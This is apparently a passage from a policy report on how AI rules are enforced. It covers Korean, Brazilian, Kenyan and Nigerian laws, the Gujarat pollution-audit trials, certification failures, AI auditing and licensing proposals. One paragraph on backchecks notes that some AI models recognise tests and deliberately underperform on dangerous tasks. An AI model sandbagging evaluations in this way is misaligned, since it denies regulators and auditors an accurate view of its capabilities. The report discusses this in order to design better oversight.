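In Korea, the strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Schwab and colleagues explain that the Korean decree adds two conditions: the model must be state of the art, and its risks must be severe. The computing threshold is close to a bright-line rule, at least for an official who can see the records, but the other two conditions need expert judgement, and a company can dispute either.

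The Framework Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines, banks and other financial companies should report AI incidents immediately. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notice that may fill part of this gap for the largest models.

### Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

Brazil's Senate passed PL 2338/2023 in December 2024. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies said that the Chamber's version was still being drafted and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Chamber then postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 others attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA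 e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

The bill would make developers report serious incidents, but Article 42 leaves the deadline to sectoral authorities. The Senate's text would also require judges to reverse the burden of proof when an AI system's workings make it too hard for a victim to prove the case. That would remove one obstacle for the lender's customers, but they would still face the cost of a lawyer and the ten-year wait.

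Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would create an AI Commissioner with broad powers. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists the office's tasks as including risk assessments, audits, inspections, complaints, a public register of high-risk systems and a nationwide literacy programme. The Commissioner would need a relevant master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years managing institutions. Kenya surely has such people, but technology companies also want to hire them, and the Commissioner's pay would depend on the advice of the state salaries commission.

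The bill has several weak points that the theory of enforcement would predict. Its definition of a high-risk system, quoted by the law firm Oraro, ends with the words "as prescribed by regulations", so companies can't be sure whether they need a risk assessment until a minister writes those regulations. The same minister would make the rules for investigations and appeals, and could recommend that the President remove the Commissioner for incompetence, which would give a company that wanted to stop an investigation a reason to lobby the minister.

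The penalties are also low for large companies. Deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment carries a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), up to two years in prison, or both. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the European Commission estimates that complying with the EU's rules costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. If complying in Kenya costs half the lower figure, or about $14,000, then by Becker's calculation even the maximum fine would make compliance worthwhile only if the chance of conviction were above 36%. Prison might worry directors more, but a court could convict them only if they knew of the offence and had not exercised due diligence.

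Giving the Commissioner false information, or failing to submit a required report, carries a fine of at most 1 million shillings and six months in prison. That fine is a fifth of the one for skipping the assessment, so a company that has skipped it has good reason to obstruct the investigation.

The Senate's technology committee objected to the bill for the opposite reason. In October 2026 it found the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* similarly warns that borrowing from the EU imposes burdens meant for much richer economies. This objection and the opposite one can both be right, because the maximum fine of $39,000 is the same for everyone. It could close a Nairobi start-up but would barely affect a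 foreign developer. By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and wait for a national policy before legislating (Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

Nigeria's Digital Economy Bill was in committee on 30 July 2026. Schwab and colleagues report that it would place assessment duties on developers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors, as Kenya's bill would. The Nigerian bill contains no duty to report serious incidents. An accreditation scheme needs a regulator who can recognise a bad audit, which is harder than noticing that an audit wasn't done.

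### What each mechanism depends on

Across these laws and bills, the five mechanisms depend on the following people and institutions:

| Mechanism | Who detects | Who decides | Who collects | Expertise presumed | What happens if that link is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims, if they can get the logs | A civil court | The victim, with the help of court officers; a foreign court if the assets are abroad | Judges who can weigh technical evidence; lawyers who take small claims | Victims give up or settle cheaply, and careless companies keep what they saved |
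| Third-party audit | The auditor; under most EU assessments, the developer itself | A regulator or buyer who reads the result | The regulator or buyer, by refusing the product | Auditors who can test models; an accreditor who can spot a bad test | Certificates say little about safety, and companies still pay for them |
| Licensing | An inspector, or anyone who checks a public register | A regulator, then an appeal court | The regulator by suspension; police if the company carries on | Little to check a permit, a lot to decide who deserves one | Law-abiding companies apply and others operate without; officials may sell permits |
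| Incident reporting | The company; failing that, an employee or journalist | An authority that can investigate a report, or a missing one | A regulator or attorney general, often through a court | Engineers who can read logs and compare incidents | A company that hides its incidents looks as safe as one that has none |
| Use restrictions | The developer, on its own servers; for open-weight models, almost nobody | The developer, otherwise a court | The developer by closing the account; a court through damages | Staff who recognise misuse; judges who understand software licences | The terms restrain only users who would have behaved anyway |

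Of these needs, the laws cover assessment and reporting most fully. They cover compensation much less, and the EU leaves it to national courts and other laws, such as its Product Liability Directive. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their acceptable use policies, but leaves the developers to enforce those restrictions.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

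Those seven texts include some of the most ambitious in the world. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues better shows what is normal outside the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in twenty jurisdictions. They looked for rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. They left out military and national security rules, used AI to help extract the provisions, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

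They found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They also recorded 205 "confirmed absences", where a completed search had found nothing, to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had examined. South Africa had no relevant provisions after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April.

Eighty-five of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 and Brazil 18, mostly in rules for courts and elections and in criminal law, while ten jurisdictions have none. Among the 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI, 90 allow companies or agencies to assess themselves. Only six are in binding law, and two of those, one European and one Korean, apply to the company that built the model. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

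The laws are weakest on detection. Of 127 prohibitions, 56% don't specify who would detect a breach. Over half of the rest rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and another 30% of the rest don't name the body responsible. Only about eight prohibitions name an outside monitor, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore. The strictest rules are the least likely to provide for detection, with 27 of the 39 absolute bans specifying no means of doing it.

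The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't represent the world as a whole. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well on them. And a long guideline adds more provisions to the counts than a short statute, even if the statute matters more.

### A four-part test for reporting duties

The mapping's most useful idea is a test of whether a duty to report can be enforced. The law needs to specify who receives the report, what event triggers the duty, when the report is due, and what the consequence is for not reporting. Europe's data protection law does all four for data breaches, because a company must notify a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

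AI rules seldom require anyone to report serious incidents. The researchers found 27 operative provisions on reporting and 78 confirmed absences, counted by database entry rather than by country. Eight jurisdictions, including Canada and Switzerland, have no reporting duty of any kind, and France and Germany have only the EU's. Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for noncompliance, and only six set a definite deadline.

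Three provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. The first is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, and the second is the clause that applies its schedule to companies reporting directly to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report failures of their own generative AI. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report a serious incident. California's SB 53, which the mapping excludes, also states both. It requires developers to report a defined list of incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and sets a $1 million penalty.

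Article 55 fails the test because it sets no deadline. Schwab and colleagues reason that nobody can breach a duty without a deadline. That goes too far, because if a developer hid a serious incident for six months, the AI Office could surely show "undue delay". The missing deadline matters most where enforcement is weakest, since a new regulator with six staff would have a much harder time proving delay against a company's lawyers and might never try.

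India's AI governance guidelines separate reporting from punishment, on the debatable assumption that companies will report more if they have less to fear.

A provision can also pass all four parts and still fail to cover the harm. Many countries route AI incidents through reporting systems that they built for something else, which gives them an experienced regulator but keeps the old rules about what must be reported. The lender might have nothing to report if its agent leaked no data, interrupted no service and made no payment that looked like money laundering. Every duty in the sample covers only a company's or agency's own systems, so no authority is responsible for noticing that the same model is misreading dates at nine other lenders.

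### What the texts cannot show

The mapping records what rules require. It doesn't cover whether companies file the reports or authorities read them, because enforcement can't be learned from the text of a statute. The researchers also coded each body's legal powers, but didn't check whether it has the staff or money to use them.

This can make a country look weaker than it is. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issues guidance that banks follow because they could lose their licences. Chile's consumer agency only recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI, but those on commercial sites now do.

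Each of these examples depends on an authority that companies already take seriously. Where they don't, the 22% figure is likely to be wrong in the opposite direction, because a binding duty may have less effect than a Japanese guideline. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of this governance works.

Schwab and colleagues also read the whole pattern more favourably. The focus on deployers may be deliberate rather than a failed attempt to regulate models, since it relies on supervisors who already have power over those companies. On this reading, the governments have already done what Leicht recommends. The financial sector provides some support for this, as four documents from financial authorities contain 15 of the 55 recommendations in the sample that come from a body with power to enforce them.

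The researchers present this as a hypothesis. It seems a plausible explanation of whom the rules cover, but it explains less well why parts of the rules are missing. A government that had deliberately chosen to regulate deployers would have even more need to say who notices a breach and when a bank must report one, because it would be relying on its own inspectors for nearly everything. Yet most prohibitions on particular uses of AI don't say who would detect a breach, and only about half name any means of detecting one.

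## Audits: field experiments in India and certificates issued before disasters

The bills in Kenya and Nigeria would each have a regulator accredit private AI auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has had a similar scheme for pollution since 1996, and economists have tested it in a randomised trial. The trial is probably the best available evidence on what accredited auditors report when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

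### What Gujarat's auditors reported

When the trial began, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, was responsible for about 20,000 plants. The state's High Court had decided in 1996 that inspections were failing, and ordered the plants with the most potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

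The safeguards seemed reasonable, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a plant could get a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Manufacturers went to court to end the audit scheme, complaining that the regulator never used the reports. They lost in 2010, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), and the court told the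 regulator to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives".

The researchers and the regulator had begun their trial in 2009, the year before that ruling. They randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, to work under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 233 plants an auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the auditor reported.

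Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. These unannounced second measurements, called backchecks, test whether an auditor or inspector reported the truth. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

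Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. They had placed 73% of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where only 19% belonged. They seem to have reported numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Even some very clean plants got one of these numbers, presumably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

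The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, since 39% of the particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it by lot than at plants that had hired it, so better auditors can't explain the difference. Accreditation schemes usually test auditors' competence, but Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees all along.

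The researchers tested the new rules only as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately, but two results give some clues about the parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a backcheck at one of those plants.

But each part has a weakness on its own. A plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose. If plants choose their auditors, they can look for a lenient one despite backchecks. A flat fee that doesn't cover the tests gives auditors a reason to skip them. A government that adopted only the lottery shouldn't expect anything like an 80% improvement.

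### Why some plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. A summary by Duflo and colleagues puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

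The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saved its harshest measures for the worst offenders. A plant risked little by honestly reporting slightly too much pollution. The regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and about a tenth of the plants lost a utility at least once in the year before the trial. But closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit.

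The trial therefore fixed one step of enforcement, detection, in a state where the later steps already worked against the worst offenders. A country whose regulator can't punish anyone could copy the trial exactly and get accurate reports without reducing pollution.

The new rules also did nothing about plants that filed no audit. Around 30% didn't file in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others took the risk. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones. The regulator could easily have identified the plants that failed to file, because the duty to file is a bright-line rule.

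### The reform after the researchers left

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012 and issued the revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial. The regulator would assign auditors at random and fix their fees in advance, and academic auditors would recheck their work. A national clean air plan later encouraged other states to copy the scheme.

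3ie thinks local politics helped a great deal. The courts were already watching pollution in Gujarat, citizens were angry, and even the manufacturers and auditors agreed that the old system didn't work. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, acknowledges in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the government adopted only some of what the researchers had tested. Neither organisation lists paying auditors for accuracy among the changes.

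*Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution, has the best evidence on how the new scheme worked. The national auditor examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, mostly on large plants such as refineries and power stations. The pollution readings in them didn't match those from the regulator's own inspections or from the plants' automatic monitors. Only six reports estimated the total amount of pollution released, and five of those estimates were wrong. The scheme's auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, although there is a separate limit for the night. The regulator hadn't challenged them about the missing figures, and it didn't publish the reports.

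In 2018, the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits the regulator had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, but the number of samples it took each year rose by only a quarter.

This suggests that hardly anyone was comparing the auditors' figures with other measurements, which is the purpose of a backcheck. It doesn't prove that the reform failed, because the national auditor doesn't say whether the audits understated pollution, and refineries are very different from the small textile factories in the trial. The researchers had warned that the results might fade, for example if the people doing the backchecks began colluding with the auditors.

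India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules in August 2025. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random but leave their fees to later guidelines. A new agency will monitor the auditors, though its listed duties don't include unannounced second measurements. The rules also mention audits that a company assigns itself, and it isn't clear how these fit with random assignment. The experts in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

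One clause makes a government official's findings final if they conflict with an auditor's. This helps when the auditor is lying, but it also lets a corrupt official overrule an honest auditor.

### More inspections, chosen at random

The same four economists tested the regulator's own inspections in a second Gujarat experiment, run alongside the first and published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random, so that officials couldn't pick their targets.

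Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator severely punished only extreme violators, and the extra visits found fewer of them than the visits officials had planned themselves. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the worst might get ten. The economists estimated that inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding about compliance.

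Precise rules are attractive in weak states partly because they limit the discretion that corrupt officials can sell. In Gujarat, however, the benefit of officials' knowledge of the plants outweighed any harm from favouritism. The two experiments are compatible because assigning auditors at random stops companies from hiring lenient ones, while choosing plants to inspect at random is a poor way to find the worst polluters.

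A new AI regulator would have less to gain from discretion at first. Gujarat's officials had years of inspection records, but a new office with six staff wouldn't know which of a thousand lenders had the most dangerous AI agent. It would probably have to start with complaints and some random visits, then target its inspections more as it learned.

### Certificates in Karachi and Brumadinho

In August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international labour standard that covers fire safety. A local subcontractor had inspected the factory for RINA. About three weeks after the certification, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Under SA8000, the factory pays the certifier, while foreign buyers rely on the result.

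A Pakistani court found in 2020 that extortionists had started the fire, but that doesn't explain why the exits were locked. RINA denied that its audit was to blame. Victims' families and their supporters complained to the Italian government office that mediates disputes over multinational companies' conduct. Mediation produced a draft settlement, but RINA declined to sign it, and the office couldn't force it to. KiK, the German retailer that bought most of the factory's output, agreed to pay more than $5 million in compensation.

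In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. Brazilian rules required these declarations, but the dam's owner, the mining company Vale, hired and paid the company that made them.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. A factor of 1 means the dam is about to fail, and experts had recommended at least 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another consultancy had refused to accept the dam as stable, and Vale had replaced it. One of TÜV SÜD's engineers had predicted in an email that Vale would press them to sign even if the dam didn't pass.

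In 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged Vale and TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay the equivalent of about $7 billion for the damage. Victims also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where hearings began that year. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

These cases are famous because the certificates were wrong, so they can't show how often certificates are wrong. The Gujarat experiment provides better evidence on that. But the cases do show that certificates can fail in different ways. In Karachi, an unannounced second visit might well have helped, since anyone can see a locked door. (Clothing buyers later paid for inspections of this kind in Bangladesh.) At Brumadinho, a backcheck would probably have confirmed the engineers' safety factor of 1.09. That figure was worrying, but the dam was certified as "stable", and nobody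 with the power to close the mine insisted on a higher one. An AI certificate that says only "passed" could also hide a narrow margin, so regulators should ask for the scores as well.

The cases also suggest that victims can't count on lawsuits to keep certifiers honest. RINA and TÜV SÜD are large, wealthy companies, yet victims had to pursue them in Europe for years. Many organisations that test AI models have only a few dozen employees and couldn't pay the damages after any serious disaster.

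### Who audits AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits for the companies that build the most capable models. They say lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and their fees shouldn't depend on what they find. An audit firm also shouldn't rely too heavily on one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few clients.

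Audit firms should also keep auditing separate from consulting and disclose their financial ties. People who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on an audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

These are sensible rules, but several resemble the safeguards that Gujarat already had when its auditors were making up readings. The most important safeguard was missing there, because plants still chose and paid their auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an auditor on a fixed fee may hope for more work from the same developer, or for access to its next model. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry might pay instead, but they don't recommend any of these because there is so little evidence. They wanted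 progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Gujarat trial is part of that limited evidence, and it supports paying auditors from a central fund and having someone other than the developer assign them.

AI developers have more power over their assessors than Gujarat's textile factories had over their auditors. A factory could choose its auditor, but the law required it to have one. Most outside testing of frontier models is voluntary and governed by confidential contracts that the developer negotiates, and an assessor who annoys a developer may not get access to its next model.

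A lottery also needs enough auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier models. Many of their organisations specialise, for example in biological weapons or deception by models, so a lottery for the biology tests might have only one or two eligible auditors.

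Rules for companies that use AI often let the company choose its auditor too, as New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software does. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents from the research literature on audits of how AI models work together with the data, software and people around them. Most had no independent outside auditor, nearly three quarters used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard.

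About two thirds of the documents in the review only propose a method, and its literature search ended in November 2024, so it is not a count of AI audits in general. It is better evidence of what researchers call an audit than of which audits companies buy.

It does cover the kind of audit that would have helped the lender whose agent emptied 4,000 accounts. The harm came from how the agent read the lender's date field, so the model may have been fine, and an audit of the model alone would probably have missed the problem. A study that Davis and colleagues cite found that 57% of measures for responsible AI tested the model and only 3% tested the whole system.

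### Countries with few AI auditors

Auditors are even scarcer in poorer countries. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's 2026 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. "Assurance" here means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result.

Lack of money is a large part of the problem. Running one well-known set of tests on 30 language models took about $38,000 in access fees for the closed models and about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. India's initial budget for this work was roughly $2 million and Brazil's $7 million, compared with $65 million for Britain's AI safety institute in 2025. Certification bodies in many developing countries also lack the staff to assess AI systems at all.

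Existing tests may also measure the wrong things. A widely used test for bias covers race, religion and gender but not caste, which matters a great deal in India. To adapt it, Indian researchers had to check the questions by hand, add new ones, translate them into seven languages and develop new ways of scoring the answers.

There is also little local demand for audits. One interviewee said that the companies in developing countries that pay for assurance mostly have foreign clients, and do so because of laws such as the EU AI Act. If so, auditors will mostly examine what European regulators care about, and a lender with only local customers may never be audited.

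Dias suggests that countries that find technical tests too difficult could begin by checking companies' internal practices and the assessors' expertise. This is much cheaper, and a poor country may have no better option. But the Karachi case shows the risk, since SA8000 also relies heavily on management procedures. A certificate showing that a lender has a testing policy doesn't show that anyone tested the agent. Some of the practitioners wanted international standards to emphasise professional expertise and transparency over particular methods or pass marks. The Gujarat audits give some reason to doubt this approach, since the auditors had the expertise and a standard report format and still invented the numbers.

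A regulator without any AI experts could still apply one lesson from Gujarat and check whether an audit's price covers the work. Plants there paid about 60% of what a proper audit cost. If an AI auditor charges $500 for tests that need $5,000 of computing and staff time, it probably didn't run them. The regulator could also ask for the computing bill and have the cloud company confirm it, since an auditor could forge the bill.

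Dias warns that stricter requirements for auditors could drive local assessors out of business, because many lack internationally recognised credentials. That would leave the work to foreign firms that may know nothing about caste. Neighbouring countries could instead share a pool of auditors and a fund to pay them, which would also make it more practical to assign auditors by lottery.

### What a backcheck of an AI test would be

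A backcheck of an AI audit would require the auditor to keep the questions it put to the model, all the answers, the settings and the exact version of the model. The regulator would then choose a fifth of the tests at random and give them to a second team, perhaps at a university that never competes for audits. Where possible, the team would repeat the tests through an ordinary customer account, so that the company couldn't give it a safer version. Tests that need confidential access would be harder to repeat in secret. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it, and to verify that the system they tested is the one customers use.

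This would work almost as well for the lender's agent as it did for soot. The second team could make up 500 loan records with known payment dates, feed them to the agent in a copy of the lender's system, and count how many up-to-date loans it treated as in default. If the auditor had reported no errors and the second team found 60, the auditor would have to explain the difference. The regulator would need the correct answers for the test records but very little knowledge of AI.

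For many of the dangers that worry governments most, there is no known correct result to check an audit against. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings. But an auditor might ask a chatbot for help making a nerve agent and get useful answers 4% of the time, while a second team with better phrasing gets them 30% of the time. The auditor may have been honest but less skilled. If its pay depended on matching the second team, as in Gujarat, it would learn to copy that team's methods, including whatever those methods miss.

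There is also no agreement on what score would be safe. Brundage and colleagues say that no accepted criteria for auditing frontier models are detailed enough. Dias describes a pilot in Singapore that paired 17 companies that use AI with specialist testers. In the pilot, acceptable error rates were very different for medical systems and customer service chatbots. Although a backcheck can reveal that an auditor invented its results, it can't show that the auditor ran the right tests.

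Auditors and regulators could agree on the questions, the method and the pass mark before anyone sees a result, so that a second team doing a backcheck could repeat the same test. But a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it, so the second team would need questions of the same kind that the developer had never seen. Somebody would have to write those questions and keep them secret, and in biology the questions themselves can be dangerous.

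AI models also change more quickly than factories. In the trial, half of the backchecks happened within ten days of the audit, too soon for a boiler to have changed much. A developer may have updated its model twice in that time, so a different result would not show that the audit was wrong unless the backcheck tested a saved copy of the old version.

Unannounced inspections also work less well for AI models than for factories. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters only on that day, which a surprise visit would expose. But some AI models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks, and an unannounced test may be just as easy for them to recognise.

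Finally, the second team might miss a rare failure. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a backcheck of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. The auditor and the second team could then both honestly report that they found no failures.

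## Licensing: evidence from permits, drivers and medicines

An auditor's report has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a licensing law makes the company wait for a regulator's approval. Delay helps the defendant in a lawsuit but hurts a license applicant, so licensing looks attractive in countries with slow courts. However, it also gives officials the opportunity to take bribes for approvals.

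### What an AI licence would require

The law first has to define who needs a licence. The usual trigger is the amount of computing used in training, which engineers estimate as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. An official with the developer's records can check this estimate on a calculator. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's and South Korea's.

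Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though. A developer can use distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs, to pass on some of the large model's abilities while keeping the small one far below the threshold. A law could instead require a licence for any model with a particular ability, such as finding security holes in banking software. But the developer would then have to test the model to learn whether it needed a licence, and a developer that didn't want to find the ability could test badly.

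The developer then applies, submitting its test results, its safeguards against misuse and its plans for protecting the model from theft. The regulator or outside testers check these claims, ideally by running their own tests. If the results are bad, the regulator has to refuse, and may have to defend the refusal in court against a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model. Somebody also has to look for companies that never applied.

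Refusal is probably the hardest of these steps for a weak regulator, especially if the standard is vague. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress published by Rep. Trahan's office, defined acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether a model meets that standard, so a regulator under pressure could approve almost any model without looking corrupt.

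### Proposals in the United States

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the early academic case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), arguing that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that abilities spread quickly to other developers. They discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside self-certification and stronger powers for supervisors.

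A 2024 Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created a new office in the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed giving the job to the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

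The three main federal AI proposals of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

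The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. According to the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would also create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take 18 months.

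The SAFE AI Act depends on civil servants who can understand a frontier model and who could presumably earn much more at the companies they would be testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely instead on independent verification organisations. If developers choose and pay these organisations, the bills will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on FRONTIER, notes that the bill's July version at least required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

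The US government may already be licensing models without a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the events of mid-2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration agreed. In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases but didn't publish it.

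In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls the American approach self-regulatory because six companies signed voluntary commitments in September. But a company that had seen Anthropic's models disappear might sign such commitments to avoid the same outcome.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries that a president could approve a friend's model and hold back a competitor's. Its examples are hypothetical, but if the approval criteria are secret, a rejected company can't show that it met them and outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a favour. The think tank wants mandatory disclosure and court review. Disclosure would help anywhere, but court review is riskier in countries where companies can use it to cause delays.

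### Driving licences in Delhi

The best experiment on how officials hand out licences is *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2007), which followed 822 applicants in New Delhi and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. The researchers offered one group a bonus of 2,000 rupees (about $45) for getting a licence within 32 days, just over the legal minimum of 30. They offered another group free driving lessons, and the comparison group got neither. After the applicants got their licences, they were given a surprise driving test.

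The official fee was 450 rupees, but the average successful applicant paid about 1,120. More than 60% of those who got licences never took the official driving test, and 54% failed the researchers' test.

Applicants paid the extra money through "agents", private middlemen they hired to deal with the licensing office. Officials failed many applicants who took the test, whether or not they could drive, so people paid an agent to avoid it. The researchers also sent people to ask agents for help, and found that the agents' prices depended little on whether the customer could drive. The working-paper version, *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (2006), concludes that officials made the process harder to extract bribes.

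The bonus group got licences 40% faster and at a 20% higher rate, according to the World Bank's summary of the study. Its members were also more likely to make extralegal payments and to get a licence without being able to drive. Free lessons also raised the chance of getting a licence, so driving ability had some effect.

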